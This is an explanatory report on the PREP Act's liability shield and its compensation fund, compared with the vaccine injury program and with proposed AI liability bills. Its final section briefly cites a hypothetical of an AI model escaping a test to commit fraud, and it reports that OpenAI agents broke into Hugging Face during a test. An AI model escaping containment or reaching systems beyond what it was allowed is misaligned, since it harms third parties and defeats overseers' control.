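# The PREP Act's liability immunity and compensation fund as a model for AI harms

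## How the 2005 law replaced lawsuits with a claims program

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, is a 2005 United States law that protects the people who make, distribute and give emergency medical products from most lawsuits. Once the federal health secretary issues a declaration covering a product, anyone it injures can sue the company that made it or the nurse who gave it only for deliberate wrongdoing. The injured person may apply instead to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). This arrangement was obscure until COVID-19 brought it into wide use. Since 2025, American legislators have also been debating how far artificial intelligence companies should be legally liable for the harm their systems cause. The PREP Act is an example of a law that replaces most liability with a compensation fund, and its value as a model depends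 a good deal on its details.

### Lawsuits and the vaccine bargain of 1986

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm one has wrongfully caused, and injured people enforce it by suing. It compensates them and also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to spend money on preventing them. Lawsuits also bring out facts. If a case survives the first motions, it reaches a stage called discovery, in which the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. This may reveal facts that regulators didn't know either. Lawsuits do all of this unevenly, because they are slow and expensive, and someone with a real injury but weak proof gets nothing.

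Vaccines put particular strain on this system. Manufacturers earn low margins on them, and almost every child in the country receives them, so some children will fall ill soon after a dose whether or not it caused the illness. In the 1970s and 1980s, many parents blamed the pertussis (whooping cough) component of a combined childhood vaccine for permanent brain damage. Later studies found no link, and most claimants lost, but the litigation still drove manufacturers out of the market. By 1985 manufacturers had trouble buying liability insurance and the price of the vaccine had risen sharply. At the end of that year, only one company still made pertussis vaccine in the United States.

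Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). The program is no-fault, so claimants must connect the injury to the vaccine but need not show that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, pays for the awards. An injury table lists conditions that the program presumes a vaccine caused if they begin within a stated time. Special masters, judicial officers of the US Court of Federal Claims, hear the cases. The program pays the claimant's lawyer, usually even when a claim brought in good faith fails.

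Claimants must go to the VICP first, but they can reject its decision and sue the manufacturer. Their options in court are limited, though, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the 1986 law bars claims over a vaccine's design. Families still got a lot in return for these limits on suing: a standing source of money, a hearing before someone outside the health department, and a lawyer at no cost to them.

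### How a declaration works

Congress passed the PREP Act in December 2005, amid worry about bird flu, by attaching it to a defense spending bill. Vaccine makers had lobbied for it and made clear that they would not produce new vaccines without it. The law took the idea of a fund from the 1986 vaccine injury law, but little else. Its immunity provision is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6d*, and its compensation program is in the next section, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6e*.

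Neither section applies until the secretary of Health and Human Services publishes a declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The secretary must first determine that a disease or other threat to health is a public health emergency, or that there is a "credible risk" of its becoming one. The declaration must name the products, the disease or threat, the dates, the population and the geographic area, and it may limit the immunity to products distributed through particular channels. The law lists one factor for the secretary to consider in deciding, the desirability of encouraging people to develop, make and use the product, and does not list the interests of people the product might injure.

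No federal or state court may review the secretary's decision. The secretary must give Congress a written explanation within 30 days. The secretary can amend a declaration at any time, but an amendment cannot remove immunity for past uses.

A PREP Act declaration can be very narrow. In May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus (a rodent-borne virus that can also pass between people) on the cruise ship M/V Hondius, the United States brought 18 passengers home. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) found a credible risk of a future emergency and protected the voluntary use of experimental treatments in people possibly exposed on the ship and in their close contacts. It ran only to July 18, plus a month for winding up. The COVID-19 declaration, by contrast, protects the use of COVID-19 products in the population at large.

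The immunity protects "covered persons", who include the United States, manufacturers, distributors, and the health workers who prescribe or give the product. "Manufacturer" includes subcontractors, parent companies, and suppliers of components, research tools or intellectual property. Covered persons also include "program planners", meaning anyone who runs or advises a program for giving the product out, and HHS reads this to include a private employer or a community group.

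A covered countermeasure has to be a medical product, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has normally permitted its use or testing. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* sorts these products into pandemic or epidemic products, security countermeasures (against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents), products that the FDA has authorized for emergency use, and certain respirators. A pandemic product qualifies only if the FDA has approved, cleared or licensed it, has authorized it for an emergency, or has allowed researchers to test it. Either of the last two lets the immunity apply before the evidence on safety is complete.

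### What the immunity bars

Under the U.S. Code, a covered person is immune from "suit and liability" in both federal and state law. The immunity applies to any claim for a loss caused by, or merely "relating to", the use of a covered countermeasure. Loss includes death, physical or emotional injury, fear of injury, property damage and business interruption. The claim may concern any stage in the product's life, from design and testing to labeling, marketing and injection. For example, according to HHS's Andes virus notice, the Act bars a claim that a manufacturer was negligent in creating a vaccine, or that a doctor negligently prescribed the wrong dose.

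The immunity also bars some claims for breach of contract. Brianne Dressen received AstraZeneca's experimental COVID-19 vaccine in a trial in November 2020 and suffered debilitating injuries. Her consent form promised that the company would pay the reasonable costs of treating research injuries, but it also warned that a federal order might limit her right to sue. AstraZeneca rejected her request for care and compensation, and she sued for breach of contract. The trial judge let the case proceed, reasoning that the immunity covers only torts. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on July 23, 2026.

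Judge Hartz (2026), in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, relied on the words "any type of loss" and on a comparison with an immunity law for gun makers, which Congress had passed less than two months before the PREP Act. That law included an exception for certain contract claims, so Congress knew how to write one. Dressen also argued that because the CICP does not pay contract damages, Congress cannot have meant to close the courts to people seeking them. That is a reasonable expectation of a law that replaces one remedy with another, but the argument failed. The case went back to the trial judge on a separate question, whether AstraZeneca had waived its immunity by what it wrote in the form.

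While a declaration is in effect, the Act also bars states from enforcing any rule about a covered countermeasure that differs from or conflicts with the Act's requirements. HHS used this power in its COVID-19 declaration to let pharmacists give COVID-19 vaccines to anyone aged three or over, regardless of state licensing law.

Because the PREP Act protects defendants from suit as well as from liability, a defendant who loses an early argument over immunity can appeal immediately, before trial. Both appeals courts that considered this question in the summer of 2026 agreed. A defendant who succeeds pays no damages and usually hands over no documents, so the fact-finding that a lawsuit might have done is lost along with the compensation.

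### Willful misconduct

The law still allows only one kind of suit, in which an injured person or a representative sues over death or serious physical injury caused by a covered person's willful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose", knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Congress also specified that this standard is stricter than recklessness or negligence "in any form". A company that knew of a serious danger and carelessly did nothing about it would probably not meet the definition.

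The procedure is also demanding. The plaintiff must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear the suit, and a panel of three judges takes it first. The complaint must set out each element in detail and include medical records and a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat the patient. Discovery cannot begin until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss, so the plaintiff must describe what a company intended before seeing the documents that might show it.

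Manufacturers and distributors have a further defense, which may be the strongest of all. If federal health or drug law regulates their conduct, the conduct does not count as willful misconduct unless the health secretary or the attorney general has brought an enforcement action over it and the action has ended in a penalty or other formal remedy, such as a recall. Even a private plaintiff with excellent evidence therefore loses if the government never acted. Health workers and program planners are instead protected if they followed the secretary's directions and reported serious injuries within seven days of learning of them.

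Tort law lets an injured person sue even when regulators have not acted. The PREP Act largely bars such suits against makers of covered products, so any remaining deterrence has to come from the FDA, prosecutors and companies' concern for their reputations.

### The claims program

Instead of suing, injured people can file a claim with the CICP. Congress set some of the program's rules in the Act and borrowed its benefits and procedures from an earlier program for people injured by smallpox vaccine. Claimants must file within one year of receiving the product rather than of the first symptom, so a person whose illness appears late, or whose doctor is slow to connect it with the product, can miss the deadline through no fault of their own.

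The fund compensates only serious physical injury or death. "Serious" means that the injury threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or requires medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. The immunity is much broader, so someone with a painful injury that heals, purely emotional harm, or damaged property loses the right to sue and has no claim on the fund. The COVID-19 and Andes virus declarations also protect covered persons anywhere in the world, but outside the United States the program considers claims only from otherwise eligible people at American embassies and certain military installations.

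The claimant must prove with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury. Such evidence may not exist yet for a new product in an emergency, and the one-year limit leaves researchers little time to produce it. The Act provides for a table of injuries, and claimants with a listed condition would not have to prove causation. But the secretary may list a condition only if the evidence meets the same standard, and courts cannot review the secretary's decisions about what to include.

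The program pays medical costs that insurance and other sources don't cover, part of lost income (up to $50,000 a year), and a death benefit to survivors. It does not pay for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. The health secretary, acting through the department's staff, decides who is eligible and how much they receive, under procedures that Counsel Stack reproduces. A claimant who loses can ask the department to reconsider but cannot challenge the decision in court.

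The CICP also has no levy to fund it, so it depends on appropriations from Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary has no duty to pay claims unless Congress has provided the money. If Congress provides nothing, or if the secretary takes more than 240 days over a claim, the claimant may sue without waiting any longer, but only for willful misconduct. Anyone the program finds eligible must choose between taking the payment and bringing that suit.

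| | Ordinary lawsuit | VICP | CICP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Judge or jury | Special master | Health department |
| Proof of fault | Usually needed, or proof of a defective product | Not needed | Not needed |
| Proof of cause | More likely than not | Injury table, or more likely than not | Injury table, or "compelling, reliable, valid" evidence |
| Time to file | Varies by state; often two or three years, and often from discovery of the injury | Three years from first symptom; two years from a death | One year from use |
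| Pain and suffering | Yes | Yes, up to $250,000 | No |
| Claimant's lawyer | Usually takes a share of the award | Program pays | Claimant pays |
| Court review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of money | Defendant or its insurer | Levy on vaccine doses | Appropriations by Congress |
| Suit against the maker | This is the suit | Possible after the program, within limits | Only for willful misconduct |

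The VICP is more like a court than like the CICP on most rows of the table. The two programs also have different payment records.

### Waters v. Kory

On August 26, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, made clearer how far the immunity reaches in an ordinary medical dispute when it decided *Waters v. Kory* (2026). Because the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it took the family's account as true. Edward James Waters caught COVID-19 in November 2021. Pierre Kory, a doctor who treated COVID-19 patients by video or telephone and presented himself as a "counter-culture expert" on the disease, prescribed him several drugs, including the steroid prednisone. High doses of prednisone are well known to cause stomach ulcers, especially in the elderly. When Waters spent four days in hospital that December, the staff gave him more steroids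 along with a medicine to protect his stomach. After he went home, Kory prescribed more prednisone without reviewing the details of the hospital stay, and did not prescribe the protective medicine. Waters developed a perforated ulcer and died of organ failure.

His estate brought a malpractice suit for negligence and lack of informed consent. It also sued under Connecticut's consumer protection law, but that claim failed for reasons unrelated to the PREP Act. The COVID-19 declaration covers any drug "used to treat" the disease, and the estate conceded that prednisone, which doctors have used for decades, was a covered countermeasure. The remaining dispute was over causation. The trial judge had refused immunity because the alleged fault, leaving out the stomach medicine, could be a "distinct and independent cause" of the death. The estate argued that the Act applies only where the countermeasure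 is the sole cause of the loss.

The appeals court disagreed with both. It noted that Congress had extended the immunity to activities such as labeling, packaging and licensing, which could rarely be the only cause of an injury, and that the Act requires only "a causal relationship". The prednisone created the need for the protective medicine, so the two were not separate causes. The judges declined to say how weak a connection would be enough, because here the drug had directly and foreseeably caused the ulcer. They left some limits in place. The causal link must be real, and several other appeals courts have held that the Act does not bar claims over a failure to use a countermeasure at all.

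As a result, a doctor may face a lawsuit for carelessly withholding a COVID-19 drug but not for carelessly prescribing one. The distinction makes sense for a law meant to get products used quickly, though it is hard to see why prednisone's manufacturers or prescribers needed encouragement.

The judges wrote that people in the family's position "are not left without recompense", because they can apply to the fund. The estate could have sought unpaid medical bills and a death benefit, but nothing for Waters's suffering. However, the one-year filing deadline would have passed around December 2022, and the case did not reach federal court until 2024. The judges did not mention whether the family ever filed a claim. The family's other option was to sue for willful misconduct in Washington, but they would have had to go through the CICP first, and they alleged carelessness, not willful misconduct.

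### How long the COVID-19 immunity lasts

HHS first issued the COVID-19 declaration in March 2020, effective February 4 of that year. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended it by another five years, to December 31, 2029. The public health emergency had ended on May 11, 2023, so the secretary relied on the credible risk of a future emergency. The immunity will have lasted more than six years beyond the original emergency.

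On June 30, 2026, HHS announced that it would end the declarations that had allowed emergency use of unapproved COVID-19 products. The declarations for medical devices end on December 26, 2026, and the one for drugs and biological products ends on June 29, 2027, according to a law firm's notice, Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). The PREP Act's liability shield does not end with them, as Kyrylenko's *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (2026) reported. Some other reports said that it would.

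The two kinds of declaration are separate legal acts. For drugs, HHS terminated a March 27, 2020, declaration on emergency use, according to the summary of the official notice in Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The PREP Act declaration dates from March 10, 2020, and rests on a different statute. Under its text, protection for emergency-authorized products lasts until the end of 2029, even if a declaration of emergency ends sooner. For some other products, protection ends with a declaration of emergency, but HHS defined that phrase to exclude federal declarations that merely support emergency use, unless they specify otherwise.

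A test or drug that loses its emergency authorization and never wins approval would generally no longer meet the Act's definition of a covered countermeasure, so later uses should fall outside the immunity, while earlier uses stay protected. The main vaccines' emergency authorizations ended in August 2025, but the FDA approved updated Moderna, Pfizer and Novavax vaccines that month for people at higher risk, as RAPS's *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions* reported. Licensed COVID-19 vaccines have their own channel in the declaration, which also runs to the end of 2029. Immunity for long-approved drugs in private use is less secure, because their channel closes when the last relevant declaration of emergency ends. A doctor who wrote a prescription like Kory's today might well be open to suit.

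## What the compensation program has paid, and its critics, 2009 to 2026

The CICP began taking claims in October 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic. It received 491 claims over the next decade, according to *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Most of them arrived in the first two years and concerned the H1N1 vaccine. The program received no claims in fiscal year 2016. By June 2024, it had received 13,333 claims over COVID-19 products, about 27 times the total from its first decade.

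### The COVID-19 backlog

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the HHS agency that runs the program, had four people working on it when the pandemic began. Until September 2021, people could file claims only by mail, and staff spent 20 to 30 minutes typing each one into the system. In fiscal year 2021, the program received 4,721 claims and staff began reviewing 30.

Congress gave the program its first direct appropriation in fiscal year 2022, 12 years after the first claims. HRSA then hired 32 people and later brought in contract medical reviewers. Decisions rose from 91 in fiscal year 2022 to 1,177 the next year and 1,924 in the first ten months of 2024. But by August 2024, the staff had shrunk from 36 to 29 and the contract reviewers from 30 to 15.

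GAO found that claims took 24 months on average if they went through medical review, and 14 months if HRSA rejected them at the initial check, for lateness for example. Both averages cover only finished claims, and in June 2024 three-quarters of all claims were unfinished. HRSA officials blamed the delays on the volume of claims, a staff shortage, and the lack of research on whether such new products could cause the reported injuries. A program spokeswoman instead cited claimants' paperwork, writing in an undated reply to OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks government spending, that about 90% of claims were awaiting medical records (*Comment from CICP spokeswoman*).

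The backlog has shrunk since then. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives totals for June 1, 2026. Compared with GAO's figures, they show about 4,500 decisions in two years, slightly above the agency's target of 2,000 a year, and a fall in pending claims from 10,341 to 6,756. If new claims and decisions continue at the same pace, clearing the backlog will take nearly four more years. More than half of the decisions (about 2,600) were denials for missing medical records, so HRSA has reduced the backlog largely by closing incomplete files.

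### Why most claims fail

Of the 14,152 COVID-19 claims that people had filed by June 1, 2026, HRSA had decided 7,407.

| Decision on a COVID-19 claim | Number | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for compensation | 109 | 1.5% |
| Denied: requested medical records not submitted | 2,944 | 39.7% |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,633 | 35.5% |
| Denied: product not covered, or not specified | 264 | 3.6% |
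| Denied: standard of proof not met, or no covered injury | 1,457 | 19.7% |

About 80% of the 7,298 denials were for one of the three reasons that don't depend on whether the product injured the person, and HRSA never decided that question in those cases.

Missing records are the largest category and the hardest to interpret. Some of these claimants may have given up because their case was weak, but others may have been too ill to collect records from several hospitals, or may not have understood what the program required. The CICP does not pay for a lawyer, who might have collected the records for them, and HRSA closes a file if the claimant doesn't respond to a request within 60 days. An official told GAO that claimants in Sweden can authorize the compensation program to collect the records itself, which speeds up the process.

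HRSA reached a medical decision on 1,566 COVID-19 claims, excluding those that failed on paperwork, lateness or coverage, and found 109 of them eligible, or about 7%. The equivalent rate for other products is about 15%. COVID-19 claims may have been weaker on average, but the gap may also reflect the fact that COVID-19 products still have no injury table. Most of the successful older claims were over the H1N1 vaccine, which has had one since 2015.

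Both the 1.5% and the 7% are accurate, but people on either side of the argument can misuse them. The 1.5% covers everyone who applies, and it would be low even if every properly documented claim succeeded. The 7% is how often HRSA accepts the medical case when it reviews one. Neither rate measures how many people with valid injuries went unpaid. Some of them are probably among the late and incomplete files, and others never applied. HRSA's count of 1,457 medical denials combines people who couldn't prove the cause with people whose injury wasn't serious enough to qualify, and some who couldn't meet the demanding standard of proof may still have been injured by the product. An estimate of unpaid injuries would have to start from medical studies of how often each injury occurs, because the claims data can't show that.

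### What successful claimants receive

By June 2026 HRSA had paid 60 of the 109 eligible COVID-19 claims. It was still calculating the amount for another 45, and four claimants got nothing because they had no expenses the program covers.

Most payments are small. HRSA's (2025) list of every payment up to April 1, 2025, includes 30 for COVID-19 vaccines, 25 of them for inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining. The median was about $4,200, and only three exceeded $10,000. The program's largest payment to date is $5.9 million, for a rare clotting disorder after a COVID-19 vaccine, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. The 2025 list shows $2.6 million for the same disorder, so HRSA seems to have added to an earlier award.

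These sums are a poor measure of how badly people were hurt. The smallest listed payment for an H1N1 vaccine injury is $30.93 and the largest is $2,295,929.61, both for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve condition that can cause paralysis. The program pays only what insurance and other sources don't, so two people with the same diagnosis can receive very different amounts. Someone with good insurance who misses little work may get almost nothing for a serious illness.

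The program had paid $7.45 million for COVID-19 injuries by June 2026, according to *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (Rohde, 2026). Rohde is a critic of the federal programs who follows HRSA's monthly tables. The $5.9 million award makes up about four-fifths of the total. Three death benefits, which Rohde puts at $370,376 each, account for most of the rest, and the other 56 claimants shared less than half a million dollars.

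### The older program's record

The VICP, the older program for routine vaccines, has paid far more people. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* reports 30,000 petitions filed between October 1988 and July 1, 2026. Of the 26,508 decided, almost exactly half led to compensation, and the program has paid about $5.7 billion, including lawyers' fees. Its approval rate has risen, and by KFF's count it was 77% over the ten years to fiscal year 2025.

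About 60% of the VICP's awards are settlements, in which HHS has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. The mix of cases is also different. Most recent petitions concern flu vaccine, and in 2017 HHS added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the injury table, which made many modest claims easier to win. In fiscal year 2025 the average award was about $138,000.

The settlements show how much it matters who decides a claim. According to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025), the VICP compensated 1,452 petitions in the 17 months to November 2025, of which HHS had conceded only 592. The other 860 petitioners, nearly 60% of those compensated, were paid without the department accepting their claim. In the CICP, where the department's decision is final, they would have received nothing. Some of the 860 may have had weak cases that the government settled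 to save time. But VICP claimants have some bargaining power because they can take a dispute to a special master, an option that CICP claimants don't have.

The VICP also has serious problems. A case takes two to three years on average, and nearly 3,500 petitions were undecided in July 2026. The law allows only eight special masters. The $250,000 limits on payments for death and for pain and suffering have not changed since 1986, and inflation has cut their value by roughly two-thirds. The program's funding is secure, though. Its trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and now earns more from interest than from the tax on vaccines.

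### The case against the CICP, and the replies

Congress built the CICP for small emergencies, which KFF gives as one reason the program has struggled with COVID-19 claims. The one-year filing deadline makes some sense for a small emergency. After the 2026 cruise ship outbreak, for example, health officials could have told everyone who took an experimental drug about the program. They could not do the same for the whole country during COVID-19, and more than a third of decisions on COVID-19 claims have been denials for late filing. Of the foreign programs that GAO examined, Canada's and Singapore's allow three years, Switzerland's generally five and Sweden's ten. HHS is partly responsible for the mismatch between the program and the COVID-19 claims, because it has kept COVID-19 vaccines in the CICP long after the emergency ended.

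The high standard of proof is easier to defend. When hundreds of millions of people receive a vaccine, many will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and some will sincerely blame the vaccine. In the early 2000s thousands of families filed VICP petitions claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. The special masters heard test cases, found no credible evidence of a link, and dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, most of them over autism. A low approval rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of unfairness. KFF notes that either program could lose its credibility if it paid for conditions that vaccines don't cause, and that paying for a condition as common as autism could exhaust its funds.

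In the autism cases, however, families and their lawyers could present evidence, and the special masters explained their conclusions in public. The CICP holds no hearings and does not publish its reasons for decisions, so outsiders can't check whether it applies its standard sensibly. A claimant who asks for reconsideration may not submit new documents. Outside panels had reviewed 392 such requests by July 2024. Three led to a reversal, and those claimants won only a medical review. The low number doesn't prove that the panels were careless, because most of the requests disputed lateness or missing paperwork, where the rules leave little room for argument.

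The CICP has not been much quicker than the VICP, although speed and lower cost are the usual arguments for deciding claims inside an agency instead of a court. Its full reviews took 24 months on average, which is at the lower end of the VICP's range, but that average excludes thousands of claims that were still pending.

The fund's low benefits are easier to defend if its purpose is to keep an injury from ruining someone financially. That aim is reasonable for a welfare program but less reasonable for one that replaces a right to sue, because a successful plaintiff could have recovered for pain and all lost income. Sweden's program, which drug companies jointly own, does pay for pain and suffering.

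Few people seem to defend the CICP's dependence on yearly appropriations. HRSA officials told GAO that a trust fund like the VICP's would let the program expand in proportion to need. A rough calculation suggests that such a fund would have been affordable. People in the United States received about 670 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023. A levy at the VICP's rate of 75 cents a dose would have raised about $500 million, more than 60 times what the CICP has paid for COVID-19 injuries.

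### Whether immunity secured the supply

The broadest defense of the arrangement is that without immunity there would have been fewer products, or none, and many more deaths. Much of the support for this comes from before 2005. Lawsuits helped drive manufacturers out of the childhood vaccine market in the 1980s. In 1976, when the government planned to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who would not release the vaccine without liability protection. Congress resolved the standoff that August, and vaccinations began in October.

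The events of 1976 are good evidence that fear of lawsuits can stop a vaccine, but much weaker evidence for the CICP's terms. Congress gave the companies the protection they needed then by making the federal government the defendant, so recipients who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome could still sue, and the government paid.

It is difficult to isolate the effect of immunity on the supply of COVID-19 vaccines, because the government also paid for research and promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Manufacturers had told Congress before 2005 that they needed protection, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. KFF cites concern about supply as Congress's reason for the law but doesn't measure how much immunity contributed. Some protection was probably necessary in 2020, but nothing in this history shows that the one-year deadline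 or the ban on court review was necessary too.

### Attempts to change the program

Congress has considered both abolishing the arrangement and improving it. The PREP Repeal Act, a House bill from July 2025, would repeal the 2005 law and restore the right to sue over future injuries. That right matters most to people with large losses and strong evidence. Many others would gain little, because few lawyers would sue a vaccine manufacturer over $4,200 in unpaid bills.

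In July 2026 Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, proposed moving COVID-19 vaccine claims to the VICP. An earlier bill, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, proposed the same transfer, along with more special masters and higher payment limits that would rise with inflation. By May 2026 none of the bills to modernize the two programs had advanced, KFF reported. People had filed 11,055 COVID-19 vaccine claims by June 2026. More special masters would be important because the undecided claims alone could overwhelm the current eight, who already have thousands of cases. A transfer would not help people injured by COVID-19 drugs or devices, since the VICP covers only vaccines. Another proposal would replace the CICP with a fund that is financed in advance and starts automatically in an emergency.

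In 2023 a group of injured people sued in federal court in Louisiana, arguing that the CICP violates their constitutional rights to due process and a jury trial. The law firm mctlaw, which represents claimants, sued to have COVID-19 vaccine injuries moved to the VICP, according to its *February 2025 Data Release Shows the CICP is Failing COVID Vaccine Injury* (2025).

HHS could create an injury table for COVID-19 products without an act of Congress. HRSA started work on one in February 2022 and asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence on vaccine harms. The review came out in April 2024, and HRSA planned to propose a table that November but did not. In July 2026 the department set a new target of November 2026, with public comments until January 2027, according to *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation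 program*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center.

HHS apparently missed that target too. The only report of this is *HHS's Broken Promises* (Natural News, 2026), which relies on Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. once led. Natural News has a long record of false health claims, so its account needs confirmation.

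A sound table would help people with well-established injuries such as myocarditis, because they would no longer each have to prove the cause. Program rules also give people with a newly listed injury another year to file, which could allow some of the late claims. But the secretary controls the list, and Kennedy has called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made. Richard Hughes IV, a lawyer quoted in Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, saw some benefit in a table but worried that Kennedy could list injuries without good scientific support and then claim that judges had no power to intervene. The rule against challenging the department's refusals in court, which claimants have long complained about, could also prevent anyone from challenging a table that is too generous.

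## Bills to shield AI developers or make them pay, 2025 to December 2026

AI developers have no equivalent of the PREP Act. A person injured by an AI system can try to sue the company that built it under ordinary tort law, but there are few precedents and it is unclear how careful a developer has to be. Since 2025, some lawmakers have tried to shield developers from these suits, while others have tried to strengthen injured people's claims. Most of the proposals to limit lawsuits would require audits or disclosure from developers in return, but not money to compensate people who lose the right to sue.

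### Certification in return for immunity

Dean Ball, a fellow at the policy organizations Fathom, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation, made one of the most detailed cases for limiting liability in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that earned a certificate would be immune from all tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

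A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body found that it wasn't meeting the standards. The commission could also revoke a lax body's license, which would end the immunity of every company that body had certified. Ball meant this to stop developers from seeking out the most lenient body. Ordinary carelessness would not end a developer's immunity. The victim of a fraud carried out with a certified model could often sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

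Ball argued that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that fraud victims can't sue the phone company because a swindler used its lines. He saw no natural limit to developers' liability, since almost any misuse of general intelligence is foreseeable in some sense. He expected plaintiffs to pursue the richest company involved, whether or not it was the most culpable, and judges and juries without technical expertise to write the first safety standards. He thought one bad ruling could set the American industry back in its competition with China.

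The telephone comparison is imperfect because a phone company doesn't help write the swindler's script, whereas a model can do much of the work, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledged that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, while his scheme would be voluntary.

The immunity Ball proposed would not cover everything an AI system does. He wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should" face tort liability. By that reasoning, his plan would not have protected OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026.

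Ball drew his vaccine comparison from the VICP, not the PREP Act. He cited estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, against 85% in the VICP, and called the program a "federal workaround" that made vaccines viable to produce. This is a reasonable point about the cost of lawsuits, but the VICP is a fund that pays victims, and the outline of Ball's plan has no fund. Someone harmed through the misuse of a certified model would receive nothing from a merely careless developer, either through a lawsuit or through a fund.

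California's SB 813, written by state Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by Fathom, began as a similar trade. In March 2025 the bill offered civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application certified by a private "multistakeholder regulatory organization", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The state attorney general would choose the organizations. The law firm Pillsbury described the protection as an affirmative defense to certain civil claims, which a developer would have to raise and prove in court. McNerney's office said the bill would bring independent assessment and transparency to the industry, with legal protection for developers that chose to meet the standards.

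By May 2025 the protection had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An injured person could still sue and try to prove otherwise. Lawmakers later rewrote the bill around a new state commission that would designate "independent verification organizations", according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

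California's legislature passed SB 813 on August 30, 2026, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. McNerney said California had to take the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, in a statement quoted in MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). It is unclear whether any protection from lawsuits survived the rewriting, or whether the governor signed the bill. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026) lists it as signed on August 26, four days before the legislature's vote.

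### Two opposite bills in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) in June 2025. It would make AI developers immune from civil liability for errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. The reasons given in the bill's findings are that uncertainty about who is liable for AI errors is slowing the responsible use of AI in professional work, and that professionals need clear information about the tools they use.

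To qualify for immunity, a developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the product's training data, testing, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish a specification of how the product should behave, redacting only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and tell professionals about known failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it missed that deadline and someone was harmed as a result, the immunity would not apply.

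People could still sue for recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. They could also sue over any use of AI outside a professional service, so the parents of a child harmed by a consumer chatbot would keep their claim.

The RISE Act has no compensation fund, but it also protects fewer people than the PREP Act. A patient harmed by an AI system's mistake could still sue the doctor who relied on it for malpractice. The PREP Act also protects the doctor, which is why the family in *Waters v. Kory* lost its negligence claim. Under the RISE Act, many injured clients might therefore still recover from a professional's insurer. The cost would fall on someone who did not build the product and may have had no way to spot the error.

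Three months later, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would do roughly the opposite. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and give individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general a federal right to sue over them. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in design or in its warnings, or if the product did not meet an express promise. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous, even if it had taken "all possible care".

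That strict liability would extend to products that are dangerous when someone misuses them in a reasonably foreseeable way, the situation in which Ball wanted immunity. The definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish, whereas the CICP pays only for serious physical injury or death.

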